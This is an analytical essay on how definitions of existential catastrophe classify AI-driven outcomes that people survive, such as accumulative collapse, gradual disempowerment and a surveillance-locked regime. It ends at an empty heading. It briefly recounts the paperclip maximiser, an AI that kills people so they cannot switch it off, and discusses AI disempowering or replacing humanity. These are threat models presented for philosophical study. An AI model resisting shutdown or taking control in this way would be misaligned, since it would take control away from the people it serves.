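# How definitions of existential catastrophe decide whether a non-extinction AI collapse counts

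## Accumulative AI harm and the four outcomes to be judged

An existential catastrophe is, roughly, an event that ends humanity's future or ruins it. Human extinction is the standard example. Philosophers disagree about whether events that people survive also count, and much of what researchers fear from artificial intelligence (AI) is of this disputed kind. If AI wrecks human civilisation or permanently diminishes it, but people live on, whether that is an existential catastrophe depends on which of several definitions we use.

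The more common phrase "existential risk" refers to the chance of an existential catastrophe, rather than the event itself, as the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves explained in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023). Cotton-Barratt and Ord drew the same distinction in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015), a short report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and added that nobody can understand the risks without first deciding what counts as an existential catastrophe. Two people can agree on whether an AI-driven collapse would count even if one puts its chance at one in a thousand and the other at one in two.

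### Decisive and accumulative risk

Most discussion of catastrophic AI is about sudden events. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls this the decisive hypothesis, in which an abrupt, large-scale event kills everyone or causes a decline from which humanity cannot recover. Her main example is the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made famous. A superintelligent system with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible kills people so that they cannot switch it off, and uses their bodies as raw material.

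Kasirzadeh contrasted this with an accumulative hypothesis, in which AI causes many smaller harms, each survivable, that together weaken society "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". She compared the process to climate change, where no single emission matters much.

In accumulative AI harm, many different AI systems each disturb some part of the economy, politics or the military. The disturbances spread along the links between these areas and reinforce one another, and society gradually loses its capacity to correct itself, though it may partially recover along the way. Past some threshold, a modest shock that a healthier society would have absorbed sets off failures everywhere. Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, offered the financial crisis as a model in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* (2025). Over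 decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve. As long as a bank in difficulty could borrow from other banks, its troubles did not prompt stricter rules, and the system looked sound until reserves fell too low.

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) later applied the label to harms that build up through everyday use of chatbots, such as flattery, manipulation and loss of privacy, and treated these as a separate concern from existential threats. Kasirzadeh's sense requires the harms to end in collapse, and only that sense bears on the definition of existential catastrophe.

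### The perfect storm

Kasirzadeh illustrated her hypothesis with "the perfect storm MISTER", a story set in 2040. MISTER stands for Manipulation, Insecurity threats, Surveillance and erosion of Trust, Economic destabilisation, and Rights infringement. In the story, AI assistants and internet-connected appliances run most of daily life, and all of these harms have been growing for years.

In the accumulative scenario, civilisation is still standing, but deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals steal identities through smart mirrors and refrigerators, and networks of hijacked devices are used in increasingly sophisticated attacks on power grids and communications. Small private laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Democracies and dictatorships both monitor their citizens, who censor themselves in response. Automation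 has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of global wealth. The world economy has split into an American-led bloc and a Chinese-centred one.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids across three continents at once. Blackouts cut off essential services for billions of people. Financial markets, already unstable, collapse. Protests and riots follow, and after years of disinformation people are too distrustful to cooperate in restoring order. Faults in AI systems that were minor in calm conditions become serious and spread to healthcare and communication networks. Governments absorbed in their own emergencies cannot mount a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. (The pathogens play no part in the ending.)

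This is a thought experiment, and Kasirzadeh attached no probability to it. At the end of the story, recovery is extremely hard and irreversible collapse is a real possibility, but the story does not cover the next few centuries, so it leaves open whether the survivors recover. The permanence comes from the word "unrecoverable" in the hypothesis. Anyone who accepts that word has already settled most of the question of how to classify the collapse. Kasirzadeh did allow for a weaker reading, in which the accumulated harms lead to a catastrophe that is not existential.

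She also considered the objection that earlier civilisations have collapsed without causing human extinction or ruling out recovery. She replied that the modern world is far more tightly connected than any earlier civilisation, so a local failure can quickly become global, as happened with COVID-19. I think this answers only half the objection. Tight connection explains why a collapse would spread, and perhaps why no unharmed neighbour would be left to help, but it does not explain why nobody would rebuild later, which matters most here.

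Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, made the general point that a claim of permanence needs evidence beyond that showing the damage would be severe.

### Disempowerment without collapse

Humanity could also lose control of its future while everything keeps working. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because they need people. This dependence gives people a less visible means of control than voting and consumer choice. Firms need workers, whose wages then make them customers worth serving. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and police officers, and police officers can refuse an order. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP.

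If AI does the same work better and more cheaply, institutions stop depending on people, and people lose influence over them. Companies that insist on close human oversight lose business to companies that don't. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, much as states that live on oil revenue do now. People also can't easily use one institution to repair another. If a government shares out the wealth from AI so that nobody goes hungry, for example, its citizens depend on a state that no longer depends on them. All this can happen without any AI system plotting it, because people and institutions are only following their local incentives.

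Kulveit and colleagues distinguished two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than they are today, but nearly all economic activity serves purposes that have nothing to do with them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a wealthy economy because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials. Kulveit and colleagues held that permanent disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, and that even relative disempowerment would be an enormous loss of human potential. They also thought that extinction could plausibly follow, which would make the outcome easy to classify. The outcome is hard to classify if people stay alive and well fed.

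Evidence from present-day use bears on this only indirectly. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, for signs that they might distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. The most common severe kind was potential for distorted beliefs, which appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, moderate or severe potential seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not establish why. A user who regrets sending a message that an AI wrote can still write the next one alone, and the researchers distinguished the effects they studied from the more permanent and structural loss that Kulveit and colleagues had described.

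In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) doubted both the MISTER story and gradual disempowerment. He argued that in both, feedback only makes matters worse and society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition, whereas past technologies have met with conflict and organised resistance. That is a good reason to think the scenarios less likely, but it doesn't affect whether they would count as existential catastrophes if they happened.

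### Four test cases

Four invented outcomes make the definitions easier to compare. They are illustrations, with details such as the 300 years chosen for convenience.

- *Recovered collapse*: accumulated AI harms bring down industrial civilisation, much as in the MISTER story. People rebuild it after 300 years, and it then thrives.
- *Unrecovered collapse*: the same harms cause the same collapse, but nobody ever rebuilds industrial civilisation. People live on without it.
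- *Lasting disempowerment*: a rich society keeps running under AI systems, while humans permanently lose influence over it.
- *Locked-in regime*: AI surveillance keeps a harsh world government in power, and there is only a small chance that anyone will overthrow it.

On the day of the collapse, the recovered and unrecovered cases look identical, with the same cities dark and the same number of people dead. As Sienicki and Sienicki observed, similar losses can be temporary in one setting and permanent in another, and a failure to recover by a particular date does not prove that recovery will never come. An observer 250 years into the recovered collapse might reasonably have given up hope. Greaves raised the same difficulty about political takeovers: someone speaking soon after an AI-assisted dictatorship seized the world would naturally call it an existential catastrophe, but could not be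 certain it would last.

In lasting disempowerment, people are prosperous, so if something terrible has happened to them, it must be the loss of control. On Sienicki and Sienicki's account, this outcome requires that people hand decisions to machines and permanently lose any realistic means of taking them back. Under the locked-in regime, life is harsh as well as unfree. Vredenburgh argued that very low wellbeing among survivors can itself be as bad as extinction. If so, the regime could count as an existential catastrophe even apart from the loss of freedom.

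### The extinction-only definition

The simplest definition avoids all of these puzzles. In Cotton-Barratt and Ord's version, an event counts as an existential catastrophe only if it leaves humanity with no surviving descendants. Greaves found two faults in a version that mentions only the human species. Humanity must die out eventually, if only because the universe will one day be unable to support life, so the definition has to specify *premature* extinction. And if humans evolved into another intelligent, sentient species, or gave way to one, that need not be a disaster. Her improved wording is "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

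Both wordings clearly exclude all four test cases, since people survive in every one. Cotton-Barratt and Ord liked the definition because it marks a natural division that anyone can understand, and they recommended the plain term "extinction risk" when a speaker means only that. Writers still use the terms loosely. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review article from Cambridge University Press, includes irrecoverable collapse under existential risk but then treats the term as interchangeable with extinction risk, because its subject is extinction.

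Cotton-Barratt and Ord rejected the extinction-only definition of existential catastrophe as too narrow because of a case they called Example A. A totalitarian regime takes control of the Earth. Mass surveillance prevents any rebellion, and there is no chance of escape. The regime lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano fills the air with so much ash that farming is impossible for decades, and everyone dies. Under the extinction-only definition, the eruption is the existential catastrophe. But most of the damage was done thousands of years earlier, when the regime became impossible to remove, because after that it was only a matter of time before something wiped out humanity. Cotton-Barratt and Ord wanted a definition that would count the regime's arrival as the catastrophe.

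The example also applies to unrecovered collapse. If a supervolcano eventually killed the last survivors, the extinction-only definition would again count the eruption, not the loss of industrial civilisation, as the existential catastrophe. The example applies less well to the locked-in regime, where a small chance of escape remains.

Greaves listed further outcomes that worry analysts at least as much as extinction does. A nuclear war or pandemic might leave a small population at subsistence level, with advanced civilisation never re-emerging. Extreme climate change might permanently cut the number of people the Earth can support. She also noted that a concept wider than extinction is useful to people who doubt that extinction would be so bad. Some views in population ethics leave it unclear how great a loss it would be if future people never existed, but someone who holds such a view can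 still regard permanent tyranny as a disaster on the largest scale.

One could reply that "existential" should refer to existence. Greaves had some sympathy with this, but thought it was at most a reason to rename the wider concept, which would still need a definition. The wider definitions are based either on potential, as in Bostrom's definition, which refers to the permanent and drastic loss of potential, or on expected value, as in the definition Cotton-Barratt and Ord proposed to replace the simple one.

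## Bostrom's definitions: permanent and drastic loss of potential

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, called a risk existential if the bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The words after "or" extend the definition to disasters that people survive. Most of the difficulty with the four test cases comes from the words "permanently" and "potential".

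### Endurable and terminal risks

Bostrom reached this definition by sorting risks according to how many people they affect and how badly. A risk can be personal, local or global in scope, and endurable or terminal in intensity. Existential risks are both global and terminal. After an endurable disaster, people can recover or find ways to cope. A terminal disaster either kills its victims or permanently cripples them so badly that they can no longer live the sort of life they aspire to. For a single person, severe brain damage or a life sentence in prison could be terminal in this sense.

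Bostrom counted a "Nazi-style Reich lasting for a decade" as an endurable global disaster, "since humanity could eventually recover". He said the same of a worldwide dark age, provided it ended. He set no time limit for recovery, so a collapse that people repair after 300 years seems to count as endurable too.

Many people alive today would like to live long enough to benefit from radically better technology. Bostrom noted that if a desirable future has to include as many of them as possible, then any delay that outlasts nearly all of them is an existential disaster. On that view, even a smooth transition 80 years from now would come too late, and so would one delayed 300 years by a collapse. He left this question of value open.

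### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

The 2002 paper divides existential disasters into four kinds, with names inspired by T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper".

- *Bang*: intelligent life from Earth dies out fairly suddenly, through an accident or deliberate destruction.
- *Crunch*: human life continues, but humanity permanently loses the chance to develop into posthumanity, Bostrom's word for a society of technologically enhanced beings with far greater abilities and longer lives.
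- *Shriek*: some form of posthumanity arrives, but it is a very narrow band of what was possible and desirable.
- *Whimper*: a posthuman civilisation arises, then changes "gradually but irrevocably" until the things we value have vanished or almost vanished.

A whimper is gradual by definition, so a catastrophe need not be quick. Kasirzadeh's accumulative harms would not be a whimper, though, because they bring down a civilisation that never became posthuman. If they led to anything on the list, it would be a crunch. The definition of a crunch includes no condition on speed, so decades of slow build-up would not rule it out. In Bostrom's own example of a crunch, which is close to the unrecovered collapse, a primitive society lives on but never regains current levels of technology.

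### The 2013 definition and its classes

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) reworded the definition so that an existential risk threatens either the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the "permanent and drastic destruction ...". He also replaced posthumanity with technological maturity, which means economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible level. A mature civilisation need not have built every possible technology, as long as it could do so quickly and easily. Bostrom again divided existential risks into four classes.

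- *Human extinction*: humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity.
- *Permanent stagnation*: humanity survives but never reaches maturity. Civilisation may collapse for good (unrecovered collapse), level off far below maturity (plateauing), or go on collapsing and recovering (recurrent collapse).
- *Flawed realisation*: humanity reaches maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". It may never put its technology to good use (unconsummated realisation), or it may do so at first under arrangements that are bound to degenerate (ephemeral realisation).
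- *Subsequent ruination*: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, which later events permanently ruin. Bostrom thought hostile aliens might be the main danger here.

"Dismally" means that the outcome allows only a small part of the value that people could otherwise have achieved, and "irremediably" means that nobody can feasibly put it right. Deciding whether a realisation is flawed therefore takes a value judgement, but Bostrom pointed out that stagnation can be identified without one, because it depends only on whether humanity ever reaches a certain level of technology.

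Oddly, an unrecovered collapse therefore counts as stagnation even if the survivors farm and live contentedly for a million years. Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, observed that an anarcho-primitivist might say that life reaches its full potential only when people return to hunting and gathering, and that no fact could settle the argument. The word "desirable" in the 2013 definition seems to leave room for that argument, but the stagnation class rules it out. Bostrom softened the result by saying that an existential catastrophe would usually, but not necessarily, be bad all things considered.

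### Destroying potential and failing to realise it

Two pages after defining existential risk by the destruction of potential, Bostrom restated the definition as life's "permanent and drastic failure" to realise its potential. He apparently meant the same thing, but the two wordings differ when people keep an opportunity and never take it. For example, the survivors of a collapse might have good soil, plenty of scrap metal and a library of engineering textbooks, but maintain a religious taboo against machines until an asteroid kills them all a million years later. They would certainly have failed to realise humanity's potential, but it is much harder to say that the collapse destroyed that potential, since they could have started rebuilding at any time.

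It is unclear from Bostrom's classes which wording he preferred. Stagnation fits "failure" better, since it requires only that humanity never reaches maturity, while a flawed realisation fits "destruction" better, since it has to be beyond repair. Yet he described a small population living miserably in a wrecked ecosystem, with powerful technology standing unused, and called this an existential catastrophe "if not reversed", although those people apparently have the means to reverse it.

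The choice between "destruction" and "failure" affects when the catastrophe happens. Destruction happens on the day recovery becomes impossible, even if nobody knows when that is. Failure depends on the whole of later history, so nobody can establish it until that history is over. The failure wording is also too broad, because it would count a free and contented society that could reach maturity but kept voting not to, as well as a ruined one. Sienicki and Sienicki chose a version of destruction, defining an irreversible collapse as one in which societies permanently lose the capacity they need to restore a viable civilisation. They added that a low estimated chance of recovery does not show that a collapse is irreversible.

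Destruction seems the better reading of a word as strong as "catastrophe". But on that reading, whether the unrecovered collapse counts depends on why nobody rebuilt, which the case leaves out.

### Would people rebuild?

Bostrom thought one might expect people to rebuild eventually, even after a complete collapse, so anyone who proposes a permanent collapse needs to explain why they wouldn't. In a note, he suggested that the catastrophe might permanently destroy a resource needed for recovery, that the human gene pool might degenerate, or that someone might discover a way for tiny groups to bring down civilisation and that knowledge might be impossible to erase. His 2002 paper had already raised the possibility that earlier generations would have used up the most accessible coal, oil and minerals, but added that surviving records of our technology could make rebuilding easier.

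Accumulated AI harms don't obviously do any of this. Disinformation and cyberattacks don't use up the coal. The discovery that nobody can erase comes closest, if instructions for building dangerous AI survived the collapse. But survivors couldn't follow the instructions without chip factories. The knowledge would become dangerous only after they had rebuilt an advanced industry, and the result would then be a recurrent collapse.

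Estimates of recovery time offer one test of Kasirzadeh's point about interconnection. In *How long until recovery after collapse?*, Jehn (2024) roughly estimated that people reduced to hunting and gathering would need about 5,000 years to return to a modern industrial society, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. Returning to settled farming would take about 2,000 of those years, or perhaps 500 if the setback was only partial. Going from early farming to a complex pre-industrial state would take about 2,500, a figure from Wand and Hoyer's work on 23 regional histories. Industrialising would take about 500 more, which Jehn inferred from the declining share of workers in agriculture since around 1500.

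Countries that industrialised late did so much faster because they could copy others. China cut the share of its workforce in farming from about 80% to 25% in 50 years. After a worldwide collapse there would be nobody to copy, so Jehn expected the slower pace. Interconnection could bring down every industrial country and so lengthen recovery from 50 years to 500, but this would still be only a delay.

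Jehn also drew on a study by Riris and colleagues that used radiocarbon dates to examine prehistoric population declines. Most declines lasted 100 to 500 years, and the longest lasted 2,000. Societies that had been through more declines tended to recover faster. Modern civilisation has been through few, so it might recover slowly.

All these numbers describe how long recovery takes under good conditions, and they come largely from societies that did develop. They are much weaker evidence on whether recovery happens at all. Jehn thought a return to pre-industrial life within a few thousand years was likely if the collapse had not ruined the environment, but was quite uncertain about any further recovery.

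The doubt is mainly about industry. People independently invented farming in various places, which Toby Ord maps in *The Precipice* (2020), but the Industrial Revolution arguably happened only once, in Britain, and spread from there. *Civilization Re-Emerging After a Catastrophic Collapse* reports the argument that it may have been a "lucky shot", because China and Bengal seem to have had most of the usual ingredients too. Another problem is that much of the easily reached coal has gone, and Ord attributed the Industrial Revolution to the discovery of coal and other fossil fuels. On whether people could build an industrial civilisation without fossil fuels, the conclusion of an Aeon essay excerpted by Gizmodo was "maybe – but it would be extremely difficult". On the other hand, Jehn noted that the ruins would be full of already refined metal.

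The fact that industry arose only once is weak evidence that it was a fluke. Once Britain had industrialised, other countries could copy it, so nobody knows whether one of them would have industrialised independently in another thousand years. The Earth should also stay habitable for roughly another billion years, which would give survivors many chances at even an unlikely breakthrough, provided people survive and the materials last. In Ord's own example of a permanent collapse, from an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, the catastrophe also ruins the environment, which makes recovery impossible. Like Bostrom, he added a separate cause to make the collapse permanent.

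A recent simulation can't show whether a real collapse would be permanent, because the researchers assumed that every collapsed civilisation restarts. In *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026) modelled ten possible futures over 1,000 years. A civilisation in the model collapses when it runs out of resources or a random hazard strikes. It then lies dormant for a set period, at most a century in the baseline settings, and restarts with a fraction of its original resources. That fraction and the rate of resource use had the most consistent influence on the results, but the researchers did not base these values on observation.

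The simulation does illustrate recurrent collapse, however. In one scenario, society starts with 600 units of resources and uses 2.5 a year, so it lasts 240 years. After a century of dormancy it restarts with 60 units, which last only 24 years before the cycle repeats. Society is active for about 38% of the simulated millennium. If such a cycle continued until extinction, Bostrom would classify it as an existential catastrophe, even though people had recovered from every collapse but the last. He doubted that it would continue, because the cause would have to topple every new civilisation without ever killing everyone, even as people tried to learn from their predecessors' mistakes. Over a long enough period, somebody would probably break out of the cycle or everyone would die.

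Torres objected that the word "permanent" in Bostrom's definition excludes a civilisation that is crippled for millions or even billions of years and then recovers. Bostrom seems willing to exclude delays of millions of years, since he called a delay of that length "brief" compared with the time open to a civilisation that spreads through space. Anyone who doubts that people will ever settle space has more reason to side with Torres, because a billion-year delay would then take up nearly the whole future.

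### Who counts as humanity

In his 2013 paper, Bostrom uses "humanity" as shorthand for Earth-originating intelligent life, where "intelligent" means capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture. He saw no reason to think that membership of a biological species corresponds to what we have reason to value. He also thought that permanently preventing humans from changing into something better could be an existential catastrophe.

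AI systems with these capacities would seem to count as humanity too. Bostrom wrote that a sufficiently powerful civilisation of superintelligent machines would already be technologically mature. In his main example of unconsummated realisation, machines that are not conscious replace people, leaving a rich and capable world with arguably nobody in it to enjoy the wealth. If the machines were conscious and lived well, the same replacement might not be a catastrophe. Greaves included sentience in her definition of extinction, whereas Bostrom left it to be considered when judging whether the outcome is flawed.

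Torres thought Bostrom's definition failed to count some outcomes that should qualify as existential catastrophes. In his example, someone uploads the mind of a religious extremist to a computer, where it copies itself. The copies make themselves superintelligent, destroy humanity, colonise the cosmos and live happily. Intelligent life has survived with its potential intact, so on Bostrom's definition no existential catastrophe has occurred. Torres called this the Problem of Bad Extinction and proposed to define the victims as the current population, or any future population that we care about. A defender of Bostrom could reply that killing everyone is a monstrous crime whatever we call it, and that the definition is about how much value the future holds. But that reply will satisfy only people who would accept, in principle, other beings replacing humanity.

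Kasirzadeh used "humanity" in its ordinary sense for practical reasons. Most research and public debate on AI risk is about people, and the leading AI companies say they work for the benefit of humanity. She didn't deny that other beings matter morally. (She wrongly described Bostrom's definition as covering all sentient beings; it covers intelligent life.) On her usage, machines that flourish in our place do nothing to make up for our loss. Sienicki and Sienicki also count human extinction as existential, but only on the assumption that it would end humanity's prospects. They wrote that anyone who thinks successors could carry on those prospects has to explain what makes the successors a continuation of us.

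### Verdicts on the four cases

A collapse followed by recovery is not an existential catastrophe under either definition, unless a good future has to include the people alive today. This assumes that the rebuilt civilisation thrives. If it and each of its successors developed the same kinds of AI and collapsed, the outcome would be a recurrent collapse.

If nobody ever rebuilds after a collapse, it counts under Bostrom's classes, because it fits both the 2002 crunch and the 2013 class of permanent stagnation. It also counts if the test is failure to realise potential. If the test is destruction of potential, it counts only when something has made recovery impossible, which AI harms that only bring civilisation down do not do.

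Lasting disempowerment is harder to classify, because loss of human control is not in itself one of Bostrom's criteria. If the AI systems kept society rich but held technology far below maturity, the result would be a plateau, which is a form of stagnation. More likely, they would carry on to maturity, and the classification would then depend on how much value resulted. A future of conscious, flourishing machines and comfortable humans might not be a catastrophe. If most resources went to machines that experience nothing, the outcome would be an unconsummated realisation, however comfortable the humans were. Bostrom made a similar distinction in a footnote to the 2002 paper, about a badly programmed superintelligence that holds humanity back indefinitely. He called the outcome a shriek if the system itself counted as a form of posthumanity, and otherwise a whimper, which seems to be a slip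 for "crunch", since the note belongs to the section on crunches.

The harm also doesn't have to come from a single powerful system. Under ephemeral realisation, Bostrom listed "undesirable forms of evolutionary and economic competition" among machine intelligences as a process that could wear away humanity's long-term potential. Kulveit and colleagues feared similar competition, but Bostrom's version begins after technological maturity and from a good starting point.

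How the locked-in regime is classified also depends on technology. A government that blocks further progress causes stagnation, and Bostrom suggested that ubiquitous surveillance might make such a government impossible to overthrow. If the government allows progress to continue until maturity, the outcome could be a flawed realisation because life under it is harsh. But the regime in the test case leaves a small chance of escape. It still counts as an existential catastrophe under the failure wording if nobody ever overthrows it, but not under the destruction wording, because the chance of escape means the potential still exists.

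## Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition: loss of expected value

The locked-in regime closely follows Cotton-Barratt and Ord's Example B, in which a totalitarian regime takes control of the Earth and there is "only a slight chance that humanity will ever escape". They thought Bostrom's definition handled this case badly whether or not the takeover counts as an existential catastrophe. If it doesn't count, the definition leaves out the kind of event we most want to prevent. If it does count, and people later escape and recover, a supposedly permanent loss was only temporary.

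They attributed the problem to the fact that potential can be partly lost. The regime takes away most of humanity's prospects but leaves a few. They therefore proposed to count an event as an existential catastrophe if it destroys "a large fraction of expected value". To find the expected value of the future, we multiply the value of each way it could go by its probability and add up the results. Suppose a free future is worth 100 and was certain before the takeover, life under the regime is worth nothing, and the chance of escape is 1%. The takeover then cuts expected value from 100 to 1, so we can call it an existential catastrophe without waiting to see whether the regime lasts.

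### Repeated and reversed catastrophes

Expected value can fall more than once, so a single regime can involve two existential catastrophes. The first is the takeover. If the chance of escape later disappears, Cotton-Barratt and Ord count that as a second, because that loses most of the remaining expected value.

Expected value can also rise, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord called an event that greatly increases it an "existential eucatastrophe", borrowing Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale. They suggested that the origin of life was one. If people overthrow the regime, the takeover still counts as a catastrophe, but the overthrow is a eucatastrophe that makes up for it. Greaves thought the two terms together described this kind of unlikely escape well. Given the evidence at the time, preventing the takeover was worth almost any sacrifice, even though it turned out far less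 harmful than anyone could have expected.

### Greaves's refinements

Greaves measured the "large fraction" against what would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. This leaves out any value that doesn't depend on us, such as the pleasures of distant aliens. If we score extinction as 0, the fraction lost is the percentage by which the expected value of humanity's future falls. She suggested 90% as the threshold, but thought 50% would also be reasonable. She didn't mind that "large fraction" is vague, because the concept of an existential catastrophe is vague in the same way.

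Choosing which probabilities to use is harder. When Cotton-Barratt and Ord announced their definition online, a commenter pointed out that discovering an approaching comet would sharply lower our estimate of the future's value, so the discovery itself might count as the catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had specified objective probabilities to prevent this. They invited readers who disliked that term to imagine the estimates of an outside observer who is well but not perfectly informed.

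Greaves examined the same problem through a case she called Secret lock-in. A dictatorship takes over the world, and a resistance movement has good reason to hope for victory. In fact, the regime's AI technology has made it impossible to remove, but only its inner circle knows this. The public later finds out. Intuitively, the catastrophe happened at the takeover, and people only learned of it later.

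Whether a definition gives that answer depends on how it handles probabilities. Greaves considered evidential probabilities, meaning how strongly a person's evidence supports each possible future. If we update these on the discovery in the ordinary way, expected value falls sharply and the discovery counts as a catastrophe. She preferred counterfactual imaging, which bases the update on what an event would bring about. Finding out about the lock-in doesn't cause it, so under this method the discovery doesn't count as a catastrophe.

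Her alternative was to use objective chances, in the everyday sense in which a fair coin has a one-half chance of landing heads even if physics has already settled the result. In Secret lock-in, the chance of escape falls at the takeover, whatever anyone believes. This leads to her Definition 4.4, which compares two times instead of judging one event. Let E₁ be the expected value of humanity's future at the earlier time, E₂ the expected value at the later time, and X the value if humanity had gone extinct at the earlier time. An existential catastrophe has occurred between the two times if

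E₁ − E₂ > α(E₁ − X)

where α is the threshold, such as 0.9 or 0.5. In words, we take the fall in expected value between the two times and check whether it exceeds the chosen fraction of everything that humanity stood to lose at the start.

Strictly applied, this definition can count a near miss as an existential catastrophe. Greaves cited President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis was "somewhere between one out of three and even". If such a war would have permanently ruined the future, an even chance of it removed about half of all expected value. The crisis would then have been at the 50% threshold, and its peaceful ending would have been close to a eucatastrophe.

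Greaves leaned towards evidential probabilities with imaging, because biology, psychology and social science might each assign different chances to the same event. Her preferred definition also restores the word "permanent", to exclude an unrealistic case in which a sadist creates an astronomical number of tortured people this century, after which life returns to normal. Taken strictly, "permanent" would bring back the trouble with Example B. But a footnote in her paper suggests a milder reading, on which there must be a loss whatever later date we start counting from. This excludes the sadist case, because the victims make no difference to the future from 2200 onwards. The regime still counts even if people eventually escape, because, judged on the day it takes over, it lowers the expected value of every later century.

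### Worked example: the chance of recovery

None of the three worked examples below comes from the literature. The numbers are made up, and extinction is worth 0 throughout.

Suppose the future is worth 100 before an AI-driven collapse and would be worth 100 again if people recovered, but 0 if they never did. With a 5% chance of recovery, the collapse destroys 95% of expected value and counts at both of Greaves's thresholds. With a 30% chance, it destroys 70% and counts at the 50% threshold but not the 90% one. With a 60% chance, it destroys 40% and counts at neither. The choice of threshold therefore matters whenever the chance of recovery is between 10% and 50%. The limited evidence on whether industry would re-emerge doesn't rule out any part of that range.

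Scoring a failure to recover as 0 treats a future with thousands of generations of farmers as no better than extinction. If that future is worth, say, 20, the losses are smaller.

| Chance of recovery | Loss if an unrecovered future is worth 0 | Loss if it is worth 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 76% |
| 30% | 70% | 56% |
| 60% | 40% | 32% |

At the 90% threshold, the collapse then wouldn't count even if recovery were impossible, because it could destroy at most 80% of the value.

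### Worked example: many small losses

Suppose that AI harms accumulate, and each one removes 5% of whatever expected value remains. No single step comes close to either threshold, but the total loss passes 50% after 14 steps and 90% after 45. If we judge each step separately, none of them is a catastrophe. The total loss counts under Definition 4.4, because the definition compares expected value the day before the first step with expected value the day after the last.

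Instead treating the whole series as a single event would need some justification. Stefánsson, in *Catastrophic Risk*, compared a train accident that killed 155 people at Kaprun in Austria with the 552 deaths on the country's roads in 2010. Few would call the road deaths a catastrophe. If raising the speed limit had caused 155 extra deaths, grouping them as one outcome might be natural, but less so if no single policy had caused them. Kasirzadeh's accumulative harms come from many separate AI systems, so they look more like ordinary road deaths.

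Definition 4.4 avoids the grouping problem, but it doesn't identify a cause. If AI harms remove 40% of expected value and an unrelated pandemic then removes 40% of the rest, the total loss is 64%. This crosses the 50% threshold for an existential catastrophe, but neither the AI harms nor the pandemic would have crossed it alone.

### Worked example: a collapse that everyone expected

Finally, suppose the good future is worth 100 and a collapse is worth 5. If the collapse had a 50% chance of happening, expected value was 52.5 beforehand and falls to 5 when it happens, a loss of about 90%. If the collapse had a 95% chance, expected value was only 9.75 beforehand, so the loss is about 49%. The same collapse therefore counts as an existential catastrophe at either threshold if its probability was 50%, but at neither if its probability was 95%.

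Greaves accepted the general point that an outcome which is already very likely is close to being the status quo, so its arrival may not count. A defender of the definition can add that something must have made the collapse so likely, and that this was the real catastrophe. Suppose the chance of collapse rose from zero to 50%, then to 95%, and then the collapse came. The three stages remove about 48%, 81% and 49% of the expected value remaining before each one. At the 50% threshold, only the second stage counts, and it happens before the collapse. This fits Kasirzadeh's account fairly well, since the final cyberattack in the MISTER story is only the trigger. At the 90% threshold, no stage counts, although together they remove 95% of the original expected value.

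The defence fails if the collapse was always 95% likely. Then there was no earlier turning point, and the collapse never counts as an existential catastrophe at either threshold, though avoiding it would have been a eucatastrophe.

Similar arithmetic shows that Cotton-Barratt and Ord's point about two catastrophes under one regime holds only in some cases. If a free future is worth 100, life under the regime is worth 5 and the chance of escape is 1%, losing that chance removes only about 16% of the remaining expected value. The loss would count as a second catastrophe at the 50% threshold only if life under the regime were worth less than about 1.

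### A small chance of a vast future

A commenter in the online discussion objected that a very valuable but unlikely future can dominate expected value. Suppose humanity has a 1% chance of settling the galaxy, worth a million, and will otherwise have a pleasant future on Earth, worth 100. An event that only rules out settling the galaxy destroys 99% of expected value, even though billions of people might live happily afterwards without noticing.

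Someone replied that this was just what Bostrom had in mind, because a small chance of colonising the galaxy accounts for much of our expected value and losing that chance would be a catastrophe. That reply will persuade only people who already accept the calculation. Greaves let anyone who prefers another theory of choice under uncertainty, perhaps one that gives less weight to tiny chances, replace expected value with that theory's measure of a future's prospects.

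Another solution is to put an upper limit on value, so that a vast future is only slightly better than a good one. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) found this intuitive but saw a serious problem. The badness of suffering doesn't seem to have a matching limit, since ten times as many people in agony seems about ten times as bad. If the worst futures can be much worse than the best ones are good, even a minuscule chance of suffering on a cosmic scale could make the expected value of human survival negative.

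Greaves's formula would then fail. If the future is worth −10 and extinction 0, the right-hand side is negative, so the formula counts even an event that changes nothing as an existential catastrophe. She acknowledged that definitions of this kind work only if premature extinction would be enormously bad. People who doubt that need another benchmark.

### Disputes over value

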